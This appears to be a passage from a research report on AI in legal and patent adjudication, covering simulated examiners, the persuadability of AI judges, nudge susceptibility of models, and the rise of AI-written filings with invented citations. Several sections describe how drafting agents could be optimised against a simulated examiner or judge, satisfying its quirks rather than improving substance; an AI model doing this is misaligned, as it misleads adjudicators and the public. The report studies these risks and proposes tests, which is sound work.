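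Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a prototype that doesn't depend on a language model's memory. They translated selected company and tax laws from several countries into formal rules, and a search program generated many ways to organize a multinational company. All the complete arrangements involved the same business, so under a well-designed law they should have produced similar profits after tax. Instead, profits clustered at distinct levels. The most profitable group used two Dutch provisions unusually often, which pointed to a well-known arrangement for moving profits to a tax haven. The program could not have reproduced this arrangement from memory, but the researchers had chosen the laws that made it possible. Language models also performed poorly at translating laws into formal rules, which would make the method laborious to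 extend.

Liu and colleagues likewise suggest testing draft rules with RL and having experts check every loophole found. That checking may be the main burden, since a regulator has to sort real gaps from false alarms and then get an amendment passed. The forum post *Can we rely on law*, which discusses SocioHack, argues that governments could still have the advantage because they control when a rule takes effect and can afford the best models. But it also argues that they are unlikely to keep this advantage unless they prepare, because private companies will probably adopt AI faster and legislatures will probably remain slow.

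The post also recommends broad standards, which let a judge reject an arrangement that follows the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. Many countries already have general anti-avoidance rules of this kind for tax. Such standards might stop many of SocioHack's strategies, though the post warns that courts could struggle if thousands of filers each brought a different plausible workaround. Broad standards also leave more to the adjudicator's judgment, so a filer who can no longer rely on a rule's wording has more reason to study the adjudicator.

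## Simulated examiners and AI judges

Trial and error at the patent office is slow, but a language model playing the examiner can judge a draft in minutes. The company with the infusion-pump valve could have an agent write a hundred versions of its application, test them on a simulated examiner and file the one that did best. The patent office would not know about the other 99. But a weak draft that passes the simulation may still fail at the office unless the real examiner misses the same flaws.

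Early versions of such systems already exist. *InstructPatentGPT* (Lee, 2024) treated patent prosecution as a form of RLHF, with feedback from the patent office. Training rewarded claims from granted patents differently from claims in pre-grant applications, and the model learned to adjust a claim's length and add limiting terms. These changes are mostly legitimate, since applicants usually win a grant by narrowing their claims. Lee tested the idea only on the first claim of AI-related patents and acknowledged that the generated text needed improvement.

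*ToC* (Yu, Liang and Hu, 2025) pairs an agent that edits patent claims with one that criticizes them as an examiner would. A search program explores sequences of edits and pursues the most promising, using a score that rewards both novelty and keeping the claim broad. Any patent lawyer wants both, but a search with these goals will tend towards the broadest claim the simulated examiner accepts, where that examiner's mistakes matter most.

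### Fourteen artificial examiners

*The Patent Lottery* gave the same 100 cases to 14 simulated examiners, all running on the language model Qwen3-235B. In each case a real examiner had rejected the application and the applicant had appealed to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, so the final outcome was known. Five numbers between 0 and 1 set each simulated examiner's strictness, how broadly it read claims, how much evidence it needed before combining earlier documents to show obviousness, its seniority and its specialization. Five profiles had one extreme trait each, and two combined several. Each profile had two slightly different examiners, so the experiment produced 1,400 decisions.

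An examiner could grant the patent, ask for amendments or reject the application, and the researchers counted the first two as favourable. Examiners with the strict composite profile gave favourable decisions 7.0 percent of the time. Those with the lenient profile did so 99.5 percent of the time, though they asked for amendments more often than they granted outright. With every trait set to the middle, the rate was 41.6 percent. Raising strictness alone cut it to 8.0 percent, while changing any other single trait moved it by at most 7 points.

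Much of the gap between strict and lenient examiners came from their instructions. The researchers told strict examiners that rejection serves the public when the evidence is ambiguous, and told lenient ones to give the applicant the benefit of the doubt. Another rule required examiners with a high threshold for combining documents to insist on an explicit suggestion in the earlier documents. The researchers acknowledge that they fixed the direction of these two effects in advance and measured only their size. Different wording in the prompt might have changed the size of either effect.

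The same instructions may explain why lenient traits appear to reinforce one another, which the researchers present as a discovery. If the separate effects of the five traits are added up, the predicted favourable rate for the lenient profile is about 55 percent, far below the actual 99.5 percent. But the prediction leaves out the effects of two instructions that only the lenient profile received, to give the benefit of the doubt and to insist on an explicit suggestion.

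The seniority result is more interesting because the prompt didn't specify how seniority should affect decisions. Simulated senior examiners still gave favourable decisions 6.4 points more often, in line with what Frakes and Wasserman found among real examiners. However, the prompt did mention the time pressure on senior examiners, and the model's training data may have included Frakes and Wasserman's research.

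In 99 of the 100 cases, at least one of the 14 examiners decided in the same direction as the appeal board. A pair of dummy examiners, one that always approved and one that always rejected, would have done so in all 100. The researchers call this kind of coverage weak evidence.

Their other figures allow a better test. The simulated examiners voted to reject 61.3 percent of the time when the board had upheld the real rejection, and 56.6 percent of the time when the board had overturned it. By the board's standard, they were only about 5 points more likely to reject an application that deserved it than one that didn't. Six of the 14 had extreme profiles and gave nearly the same answer every time, but even if the other eight accounted for the whole difference, their gap would be only about 8 points. A filer would learn little from their votes about whether a particular application would succeed.

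Chance also affects the verdicts. When the researchers ran 14 nearly identical examiners on ten pilot cases, they disagreed with one another in all ten. A drafter who tests each version once could easily mistake a lucky run for a better draft. The choice of language model matters too. With all six models tested, the lenient profile ranked highest and the two strict ones lowest, but the lenient profile's rate of outright grants ranged from 9 percent with one model to 57 percent with another.

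The simulation also omits the weakness that matters most for the valve, which is that an examiner may search in the wrong place. Its examiners receive the relevant prior art with the case, so they can't show whether hospital vocabulary would keep a real examiner from searching dairy equipment. Unlike real examiners, they also tend to overlook whether an invention is of a kind that patents can cover. They raised the issue in only one of the 29 cases in which the board considered it, so an agent that practised on them would learn to ignore a common reason for rejection.

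Two language models graded the simulated examiners' reasoning, which no patent professional has yet checked. One rated 97.9 percent of the decisions legally coherent, and the other 70.1 percent. The researchers suggest that the method could eventually help assess risks before filing, but warn against using its current output to prejudge any application.

### A reviewer inside the drafting tool

In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) used a simulated reviewer to guide the drafting. At Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories, they had AI agents turn ten scientific reports into more than a hundred complete patent drafts, with claims, descriptions and drawings. A separate language model, the judge, scored each draft five times on five qualities, using a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the results.

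The judge also wrote a report on each draft's weaknesses. The drafting agent used the report to revise the draft, the judge scored the new version, and the cycle repeated. For comparison, the researchers asked the same agent to improve its draft without the reports. By the fourth round, a fast model's score had risen from 5.43 to 6.71 with the reports and to 6.33 without them. The score of a slower model that reasoned at length rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with the reports and to 6.73 without them.

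The reports therefore added about 0.4 points to the gain from revision alone. Because the same judge gave the advice and scored the results, some of that gain may come from fitting the drafts to that judge's scoring. To compare the judge's scoring with a professional's, a patent attorney scored drafts on the same five qualities, which gave 22 pairs of scores. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

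| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | AI score minus attorney's score |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Description of the invention | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience in prosecution | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

The overall correlation looks good because the AI judge and the attorney agreed about drawings and descriptions. They barely agreed about resilience in prosecution, which is how well the application would withstand an examiner's objections and the quality a filer would most want to predict. With only 22 pairs, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, and another attorney might have agreed with the AI judge. Still, Koike-Akino and colleagues warn against assuming that a professional would consider a draft better because the AI judge scored it higher.

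The scores don't show whether an agent in this loop is improving the patent application or only satisfying its reviewer. The researchers also didn't send any drafts to a patent office to see what an examiner would do.

### Persuading an AI judge

A simulated judge weighs opposing arguments, which gives it some of the protection that patent examiners lack. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the quality of those arguments matters. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so these were cases on which competent lawyers could disagree.

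Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Each of 20 judge-model set-ups then received the facts, the legal question and two opposing arguments by different advocates. The researchers drew the arguments at random, so each advocate sometimes argued the side that had won the real case and sometimes the side that had lost. If the judges had ignored the arguments, every advocate would have won about half of its contests.

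Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability by how far the results departed from an even split:

persuadability = difference between the two advocates' wins ÷ (2 × number of contests)

Persuadability is half the difference between two advocates' win rates, so if one wins 75 of 100 contests and the other wins 25, it is 0.25. It ranges from 0, when the advocates do equally well, to 0.5, when one always wins. Across all pairs, the stronger advocate won an average of 58 to 71 percent of contests, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63 and just over 90 percent of contests.

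A low persuadability score doesn't always indicate independent judgment. The least persuadable set-up was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with minimal reasoning. It changed its decision 58 percent of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, roughly as often as a coin toss would. It changed its decision 82 percent of the time when given only an argument against its initial view. Better advocates had little effect on it, apparently because it couldn't distinguish stronger arguments from weaker ones. Larger models were steadier, but even the most stable changed 11 percent of their decisions when the order changed.

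These results alone don't show exploitation, because a judge in a close case should be open to a good legal point that the other side has missed. The worry is that an advocate could win by making the same points more smoothly. To separate legal content from rhetorical form, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap.

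It narrowed the gap in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also had two of the advocate models each argue against a copy of itself, with only one side seeing the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight tests, with win rates from 51 to 68 percent. Content therefore made some difference, but apparently not much.

Suttle and Lillis also compared results between countries. Language models probably handle US law better than Irish law, so if the judges were mainly swayed by smooth writing, one might expect them to be easier to sway in Irish cases. They were usually harder to sway there, which suggests that they were responding partly to legal substance. This evidence is weak because there were only five cases per country and fewer than a third of the comparisons showed significant differences. Suttle and Lillis conclude that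 content plays some role but can't say how large it is compared with form.

They also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges therefore seem to have reacted to something in GPT-4o's arguments that the graduates didn't consider important.

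In *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, the news site Legal Futures quotes Suttle as saying that it is undesirable for an advocate's quality to affect the outcome this much. The paper is more cautious and says that no particular level of persuadability is correct. It also has no figures for sitting judges, who are presumably influenced by good lawyers too, so it can't show that AI judges are easier to persuade than human ones.

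### Are models easier to nudge than people?

*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in a simpler setting, in which Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh directly compared 14 language models with people. The models played a game, originally designed for people, in which a player pays to uncover prizes hidden in a grid and then chooses one basket. The researchers added nudges, which are small changes in how the options appear.

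People accepted a preselected basket about 88 percent of the time, and several of the models accepted it 99 to 100 percent of the time. When the researchers highlighted information that wasn't useful, people relied on it 57 percent of the time and most models 83 to 100 percent. But people followed a random suggestion late in the game 25 percent of the time, compared with 7 to 13 percent for some models. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) likewise found that models' decisions differ from people's in unpredictable ways. A filer therefore couldn't estimate a nudge's effect on people by testing it on a model and scaling the result down.

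Models that reasoned for longer behaved more like people in the grid game, at an estimated 30 to 100 times the cost. But more reasoning doesn't protect against every nudge. In the product choices tested by *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), preselecting an option raised the share of choices it received from about 50 percent to 92 percent without reasoning and 86 percent with extensive reasoning. More reasoning made the agents easier to sway with nudges based on social influence.

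A grid game is very different from a legal decision, but AI reviewers of scientific papers have a similar weakness. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that changing only a paper's presentation can raise the scores these reviewers give it.

### From a simulated judge to a human one

A draft that does well in simulation may do no better in front of a person if models and people respond to different things. The clearest evidence comes from two experiments in which language models received the same case materials as US federal judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused a war crimes appeal from an earlier study by Spamann and Klöhn, in which the defendant's character swayed 31 judges but precedent had no detectable effect. The decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character, much as law students' decisions had.

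The other experiment used a more ordinary dispute about a car accident. The judge had to apply either Kansas law, which capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that GPT-5 chose the correct state's law every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52 percent of the time. Some of the judges' departures may have been legitimate, because one version of the case applied a standard that left room for discretion. This time, neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

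GPT-5 always gave the legally correct answer, but the judges often didn't, so using it to predict their decisions would have worked only 52 percent of the time, too rarely to be useful. A drafter who used GPT-4o to test whether to stress a defendant's remorse would have seen no effect and might have cut the passage, even though such details did sway the human judges.

A drafter may not be able to fix this by telling the model to behave like a real judge. Posner and Saran tried that with GPT-4o, and it didn't work. One explanation they offer is that the model relies on the official account of judging, in which judges follow the law, because judges and commentators describe the job that way. If so, training on published opinions may not help much either, because the opinions contain the reasons judges give and may leave out what swayed them.

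Simulations built from records of people's choices have done better, as in the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues and by Li and Yin. But those researchers could vary what people saw, which nobody can do with published patent and court decisions. A filer with thousands of its own drafts and their outcomes would be in a better position, though each draft would still describe a different case.

Some gains against a simulation may still carry over to human adjudicators. The law graduates and the AI judges agreed on the best advocate. Clear writing and well-chosen precedents make a filing easier to understand or better on its merits, and they probably help with any reader. Tricks that depend on the quirks of one kind of reader seem less likely to carry over, but nobody has tested this with real adjudicators.

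### How to test whether the gains carry over

Such a test would start with patent applications that long searches had shown to be unsound. For each one, an agent would write a hundred drafts with the same claims. Researchers would pick one draft at random and the one the simulated examiner rated highest, then give them to different human examiners. Because the claims would be identical, a higher approval rate for the top-rated drafts would mean more false grants with no stronger case for a patent.

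Suppose the simulated examiner approves 20 percent of the random drafts and 70 percent of the drafts it rates highest, a gain of 50 percentage points. If human examiners approve 20 percent of the random drafts and 25 percent of the top-rated ones, a tenth of that gain has carried over. If they instead approve 60 percent of the top-rated drafts, four fifths of the gain has carried over, which is a serious problem for the patent office.

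The examiner time needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. By the usual statistical formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent requires about 80 decisions on each kind of draft. At 20 hours per application, that is 3,200 hours, which a patent office or a large research group could provide. Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent requires about 1,100 decisions on each, or 44,000 hours, more than 20 years of one examiner's time. A small effect could still matter to an office that receives half a million applications a year, so a modest experiment that found no effect wouldn't settle the question.

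Retired examiners could take part by reviewing mock files, so no bad applications would go to a real office. They might search harder than usual because they know they are being watched, so the experiment should give them realistic deadlines. It should also compare an off-the-shelf language model with a simulation trained on real examiners' decisions, since the evidence so far suggests only the second is likely to learn human blind spots.

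A similar test with judges could begin with the case files that Posner and Saran used. An agent would write many versions of one party's brief, a simulated judge would choose among them, and human judges would receive either the chosen version or a random one. The human judges should also see the other side's brief, because an opponent might expose weaknesses that the simulated judge missed.

Simulations would not have to imitate people as closely if adjudicators relied on AI themselves. The UK government has announced that AI legal assistants will help Crown Court judges, and Suttle told Legal Futures that a model doing research and case analysis is shaping people's decisions. If a court's assistant ran on a commercially available model, a filer could buy access to the same model and test drafts on it in private.

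## AI-written filings in courts, patent offices and agencies

People already send AI-written documents to real courts and agencies. The resulting records show how many documents arrive and which careless mistakes are caught, but they were not designed to show whether a filing won because of an adjudicator's blind spot. The most detailed records come from the US federal courts, where anyone may sue without a lawyer and the courts record who does.

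### More lawsuits without lawyers

For about two decades, people without lawyers accounted for around 11 percent of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The number of these cases rose to 41,490 that year, from an average of 23,210 before AI chatbots spread, while the number of cases with lawyers on both sides hardly changed. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court. It was largest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and there was almost none in patent and securities cases.

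*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise across 2.8 million filings. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 3 points a year afterward. It didn't jump at the release itself, which is consistent with gradual adoption. But everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and neither study can prove that AI caused the increase. Some of the increase had other causes. Shah and Levy traced an unusually large rise in Vermont to immigration litigants who had deliberately chosen that court, though leaving Vermont out didn't change the national result.

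Each case also produces more documents. In the second quarter of 2025, the average case involving someone without a lawyer had 23.3 docket entries (motions, responses, orders and the like) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. For cases with lawyers, the average rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Because there were also more cases, total docket entries in cases involving people without lawyers more than doubled in the average court. Cases still took about as long to finish as before, so judges and their staff must be working more or spending less time on each document, which would make both kinds of error more likely.

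### Why AI text is hard to count

A rise in lawsuits doesn't show whether AI wrote them, so Shah and Levy used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, to check 200 federal complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) from each year. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors often flag writing by people whose first language isn't English, and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased or mixed with their own. The single false alarm among 800 older complaints answers much of the first objection, but not all of it, because the archive that Shah and Levy used contains relatively few complaints by people without lawyers, who may write differently from the lawyers in the sample. The second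 objection suggests that the true share is higher than 18 percent.

The evidence is less settled for state courts, which handle over 90 percent of US civil litigation. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026 by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same set of complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and repeats standard passages, so a detector has less evidence for telling AI text from human text.

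To choose the settings, the researchers needed filings that AI had certainly helped to write. They used filings that judges had criticized for citing nonexistent court decisions, and compared them with a set of controls. They then estimated the share of new complaints that looked more like the filings with invented citations than like those written before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, that share rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

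The three studies infer AI use in different ways, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Documents | Sign of AI use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy | Federal complaints, mostly by lawyers | Commercial detector | 18% in early 2026 |
| Cohen-Sasson | Freely written federal complaints by people without lawyers, in two areas of law | Even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favour | 13.9 points above the level before ChatGPT |
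| Stanford HAI | Complaints in Santa Clara County | Resemblance to filings with invented citations | More than a third in 2026 |

Raw counts of state court filings are poor evidence of AI use. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings there rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes, and mentions AI as a possible cause. Shah and Levy found AI text in only 1 percent of federal complaints in 2023, so unless AI use was far more common in state courts, it can't explain most of that increase of more than 10 percent. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that court administrators don't know for certain whether AI is responsible.

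### Whether AI-written complaints succeed

Among freely written complaints whose cases had ended, Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1 percent of those with signs of AI drafting and 53.6 percent of the others. More of the AI-flagged cases also ended before the defendant had answered. These results are some evidence against the idea that chatbots were helping weak cases past judges. The AI-flagged complaints did worse even though they looked more professional, with about 37 percent more legal citations per thousand words.

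Plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the AI-flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4 percent of the unflagged ones. Only 47 flagged cases reached such a judgment, so a real difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected. Many recent cases are still pending. The measure also flags some complaints filed before ChatGPT's release, so people wrote some of the flagged complaints without AI.

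Shah and Levy compared all cases involving someone without a lawyer before and after AI and found little change in how they ended. Among cases that finished within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60 to 63 percent, and settlements from 20 to 23 percent. The small rise in dismissals is consistent with judges dismissing complaints with signs of AI 7.5 percentage points more often, because if those are a fifth of all complaints, the overall dismissal rate rises by only 1.5 points.

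This is some evidence that many of the new plaintiffs have claims as good as those of earlier plaintiffs but previously couldn't put them on paper. About 79 percent of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in Cohen-Sasson's sample before, compared with 70 percent of the others, so most aren't the work of habitual litigants. Judges may benefit too. According to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even though there are more of them.

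The number of settlements more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Some of the plaintiffs who settled presumably had sound claims and received money they were owed. But a defendant may settle a bad claim because answering it would cost more, and then no judge decides whether the claim was good.

Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to justice. A chatbot can help someone write a complaint without helping them get a remedy. Still, being heard has some value in itself, and a constant win rate means more wins when more cases are filed. The new plaintiffs don't seem to be mainly the poorest, since the share of people without lawyers who obtained a waiver of the court fee fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent.

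### Complaints to public bodies

Agencies report similar pressure but have published less about it. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported in November 2026 that UK councils and other public bodies were receiving many more complaints, and longer ones, without extra money to deal with them. Many staff blame chatbots, which also cite irrelevant or invented sources. Their accounts are useful evidence about workload, but they can't show how much of the increase is due to AI rather than other causes, such as worse services.

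*Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) describes research by Chris Schmitz, which found that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026. Schmitz attributes the rise to ordinary people who can now manage the forms, not to fraud. Chen doesn't say when the increase began or estimate how many complaints AI wrote, so the figure is weak evidence about AI. The bureau also mostly forwards complaints to the companies concerned for a response. A company that pays to end a complaint is making a commercial choice, which is different from an official approving a bad filing.

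Research funders are closer to adjudicators, since they read applications and decide which to approve. Chen cites an analysis by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon in which applications to a dozen funders had risen 57 percent since 2022. If budgets stay the same, more applications mean more refusals, and weak proposals that are better written could displace stronger ones without raising the approval rate.

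### Invented citations

The errors that attract the most attention are citations to court decisions that a language model made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide tally of cases in which courts have noticed them. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) put it at more than 1,200 in early April, about 800 of them in US courts. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, later reported more than 1,600, with over 1,100 in the United States. The tally includes only errors that courts notice and write about, so part of the increase may come from judges checking more carefully.

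Penalties have grown too. OPB reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* for citing nonexistent cases, misrepresenting real ones and failing to be candid about it. Steptoe quotes the court's warning that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI".

In August 2026 the USPTO reprimanded Brian Mitchell, a California patent attorney, over false citations to the record of the patent in dispute (Nikolaidis, 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*). Mitchell represented the firearms accessories maker Magpul in an infringement suit and had filed a chart on claim construction, the stage at which a court settles what the words of a patent claim mean. The chart contained 48 citations to the patent's description and to the applicant's exchanges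 with the patent office, but only two were real, according to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*.

Mitchell told the judge that he had uploaded the record, asked an AI tool for supporting passages, and asked it to confirm that the quotations were exact, which it did. He then gave the results to a second AI tool, which missed the errors and, in his words, "compounded the problem". Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, discusses why the second check failed. A tool that doesn't compare each quotation with the original can check only whether it looks plausible, and quotations invented by a language model tend to. The opposing lawyer, who knew the patent, was so surprised that he asked colleagues to check he was reading the chart correctly.

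The order was the first over invented citations to a patent's own record, but the office had already disciplined a lawyer for citing nonexistent cases. In March 2025, the USPTO reprimanded Anthony Matos, whose trademark brief cited decisions that didn't exist (*In the Matter of Anthony Matos*). Matos said he had taken them from blog posts and articles and hadn't used AI to draft the brief, but the office still required him to take a course on AI. The opposing party pointed out three bad citations, and the tribunal found four more. Matos's client still won because the tribunal accepted the brief's argument that an earlier agreement between the parties barred the challenge. The false citations can't have persuaded the tribunal, since it knew they were false.

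In autumn 2026, two appeal courts warned about filings that were long and confusing rather than simply false. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal said busy courts could "drown in a flood of filings". The court called one family lawyer's motion frivolous and said she might face discipline. She denied using AI to write any court filing, and the judges appear to have inferred from her prose that she had.

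In the British Columbia case, a man representing himself told the court he had relied on AI. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Justice Susan Griffin identified no specific AI error in his submissions. Griffin described a wider pattern of lengthy, aggressive filings that use legal language without legal substance, and suspected that AI had written at least some of them. She warned that judges won't always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless.

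### Comments on proposed rules

Agencies that invite public comments usually can't verify who wrote them. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's proposal to add a work requirement to Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. He submitted them through the federal website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) reports that people surveyed did no better than guessing when they tried to tell his comments from human ones. Weiss told the agency and withdrew the comments, so the test didn't show whether they would have changed the decision.

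In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, Southern California's air regulator, voted 7 to 5 against rules intended to shift sales away from gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times later reported that many had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy campaigns. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written to the agency.

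The vote was close enough that the messages could have affected the result. But businesses and local officials also opposed the rules, and nobody has shown that any board member changed sides because of the messages. The use of an AI-powered platform doesn't prove that AI wrote them either, since such a platform can also find supporters and help them send a prepared text. It is more troubling that people denied sending messages that carried their names, because putting a real person's name on a message they never sent is deception whether a person or an AI wrote it.

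Campaigners can submit fake comments in bulk without language models. The New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of US net neutrality rules were fake. But identical comments are easy to group and set aside, and a language model can word each one differently. Federal agencies are supposed to respond to the substance of comments rather than count them like votes, so 10,000 versions of one argument should carry little more weight than one. Overworked staff could still miss a valuable comment among them. The number of comments probably has more influence on a board like South Coast's, where many members are local politicians.

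### The errors that nobody notices

A false citation is unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look for the case and find that it doesn't exist, but somebody has to look, often the opponent. Opposing lawyers exposed the errors in the Mitchell and Matos cases, and in a patent suit where the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had broken the rules by signing filings with false authorities. Choe-Groves describes another patent suit, *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, in which a lawyer reported his own AI errors in a brief that both sides had submitted jointly.

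The clearest known failure by a judge comes from a divorce case in Georgia. Judges with heavy workloads often ask a lawyer to draft an order for them to sign, and in this case the trial court signed one that cited court decisions that did not exist. The error came to light because the losing side appealed. Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* quotes the legal expert John Browning, who expects more such cases wherever busy judges rely on lawyers' proposed orders. The Georgia filing was careless, but nothing suggests that the lawyer or the software targeted this weakness in the court's review.

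Known cases are also few compared with the likely number of AI-assisted filings. If the 10.5 percent that Shah and Levy found for 2025 applied to all of the roughly 247,000 federal civil cases filed that year, about 26,000 complaints contained AI text. Charlotin's tally includes just over 1,100 cases from all US courts over several years. Most AI-assisted complaints may contain no invented citations, or many inventions may have gone unnoticed, and the tally doesn't show which.

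Successful exploitation would be even harder to find, because it needn't involve a false statement. If hospital vocabulary kept an examiner from finding the dairy valve, the patent office would record an ordinary grant, and nobody would have a reason to write about it. Methods for detecting AI text have a similar bias. The Stanford estimate relies on resemblance to known careless filings, so it might miss text that a specialist tool wrote and a lawyer edited.

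The poor results of AI-flagged complaints are only mildly reassuring, because most of these complaints come from people who have no lawyer, use a general-purpose chatbot, and face an opponent with every reason to point out weaknesses. A company whose drafting agent had learned from thousands of past patent decisions would have better information and would face no opponent until the patent was granted.

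## Evidence on safeguards

Nobody has tested a safeguard against an AI agent that has learned from adjudicators' past decisions. The evidence comes from human filers or from laboratory tasks much simpler than a patent examination. It can mislead because a filer that keeps adapting may defeat a safeguard that works at first.

### More time

The most obvious remedy for hurried patent examination is to give examiners more time, but for years the best-known argument about this remedy was that it would waste money. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, reasoned that few patents matter commercially, so it is cheaper to let courts scrutinize those few than to examine every application thoroughly. He had to guess most of the numbers. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced his guesses with estimates based on 3.9 million applications.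 Promotions reduce the time examiners have for each application, and they extrapolated from the effects of those reductions to estimate what would change if every examiner had twice as long.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley's assumption | Frakes and Wasserman's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patents granted | 10% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Litigation costs | 10% lower | 44% lower |
| Applicants' legal fees during examination | Twice as high | Possibly lower |

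Doubling the time patent examiners spend on applications would take about 7.7 million extra hours a year and cost $660 million. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that it would save $904 million in three ways. Patents would be asserted in lawsuits 2,436 fewer times a year, saving about $235,000 each time. Because those lawsuits are years away, that saving is worth $491 million today. Fewer challenges at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board would save another $112 million. Better first rejections would spare applicants an average of 0.56 rounds of argument, worth $301 million.

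The first two savings total $603 million, which is less than the cost, so the conclusion depends on the third, which is also the least certain. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’*, Frakes and Wasserman first estimated it at $602 million, then discounted the figure heavily because of doubts about their method. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors assess new scholarship, asks whether more time reduces the number of rounds and whether the office could hire enough good examiners. But the calculation leaves out the higher prices and abandoned research that invalid patents cause, and including them would strengthen the case for more time.

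Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, objects that no $10,000 or $20,000 examination can produce patents that survive a $1 million challenge. That is true, but Frakes and Wasserman predict only fewer bad patents. IPWatchdog also complains that it is unclear what counts as a bad patent when courts and the board apply different standards and the law keeps changing. That complaint is harder to answer. The estimate is for about 80,000 fewer patents a year, and Frakes and Wasserman wrote only that they "would hope" these would be the invalid ones. If some deserved to be granted, part of the litigation saving comes from denying inventors rights they should have had.

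Frakes and Wasserman's *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020) offers better evidence on the effect of examination time. In February 2010 the USPTO gave every examiner, whatever their grade, two more hours per application. Signs of validity then improved among secondary drug patents, which cover features such as the way a patient takes a drug rather than its active ingredient. After a promotion, which reduces an examiner's hours per application, the share of their secondary patents that the European Patent Office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. Patents on active ingredients, which are easier to search, showed no fall. Promotion may also change an examiner's motivation or supervision, but the 2010 result weakens that objection because examiners got the extra time without a change in grade.

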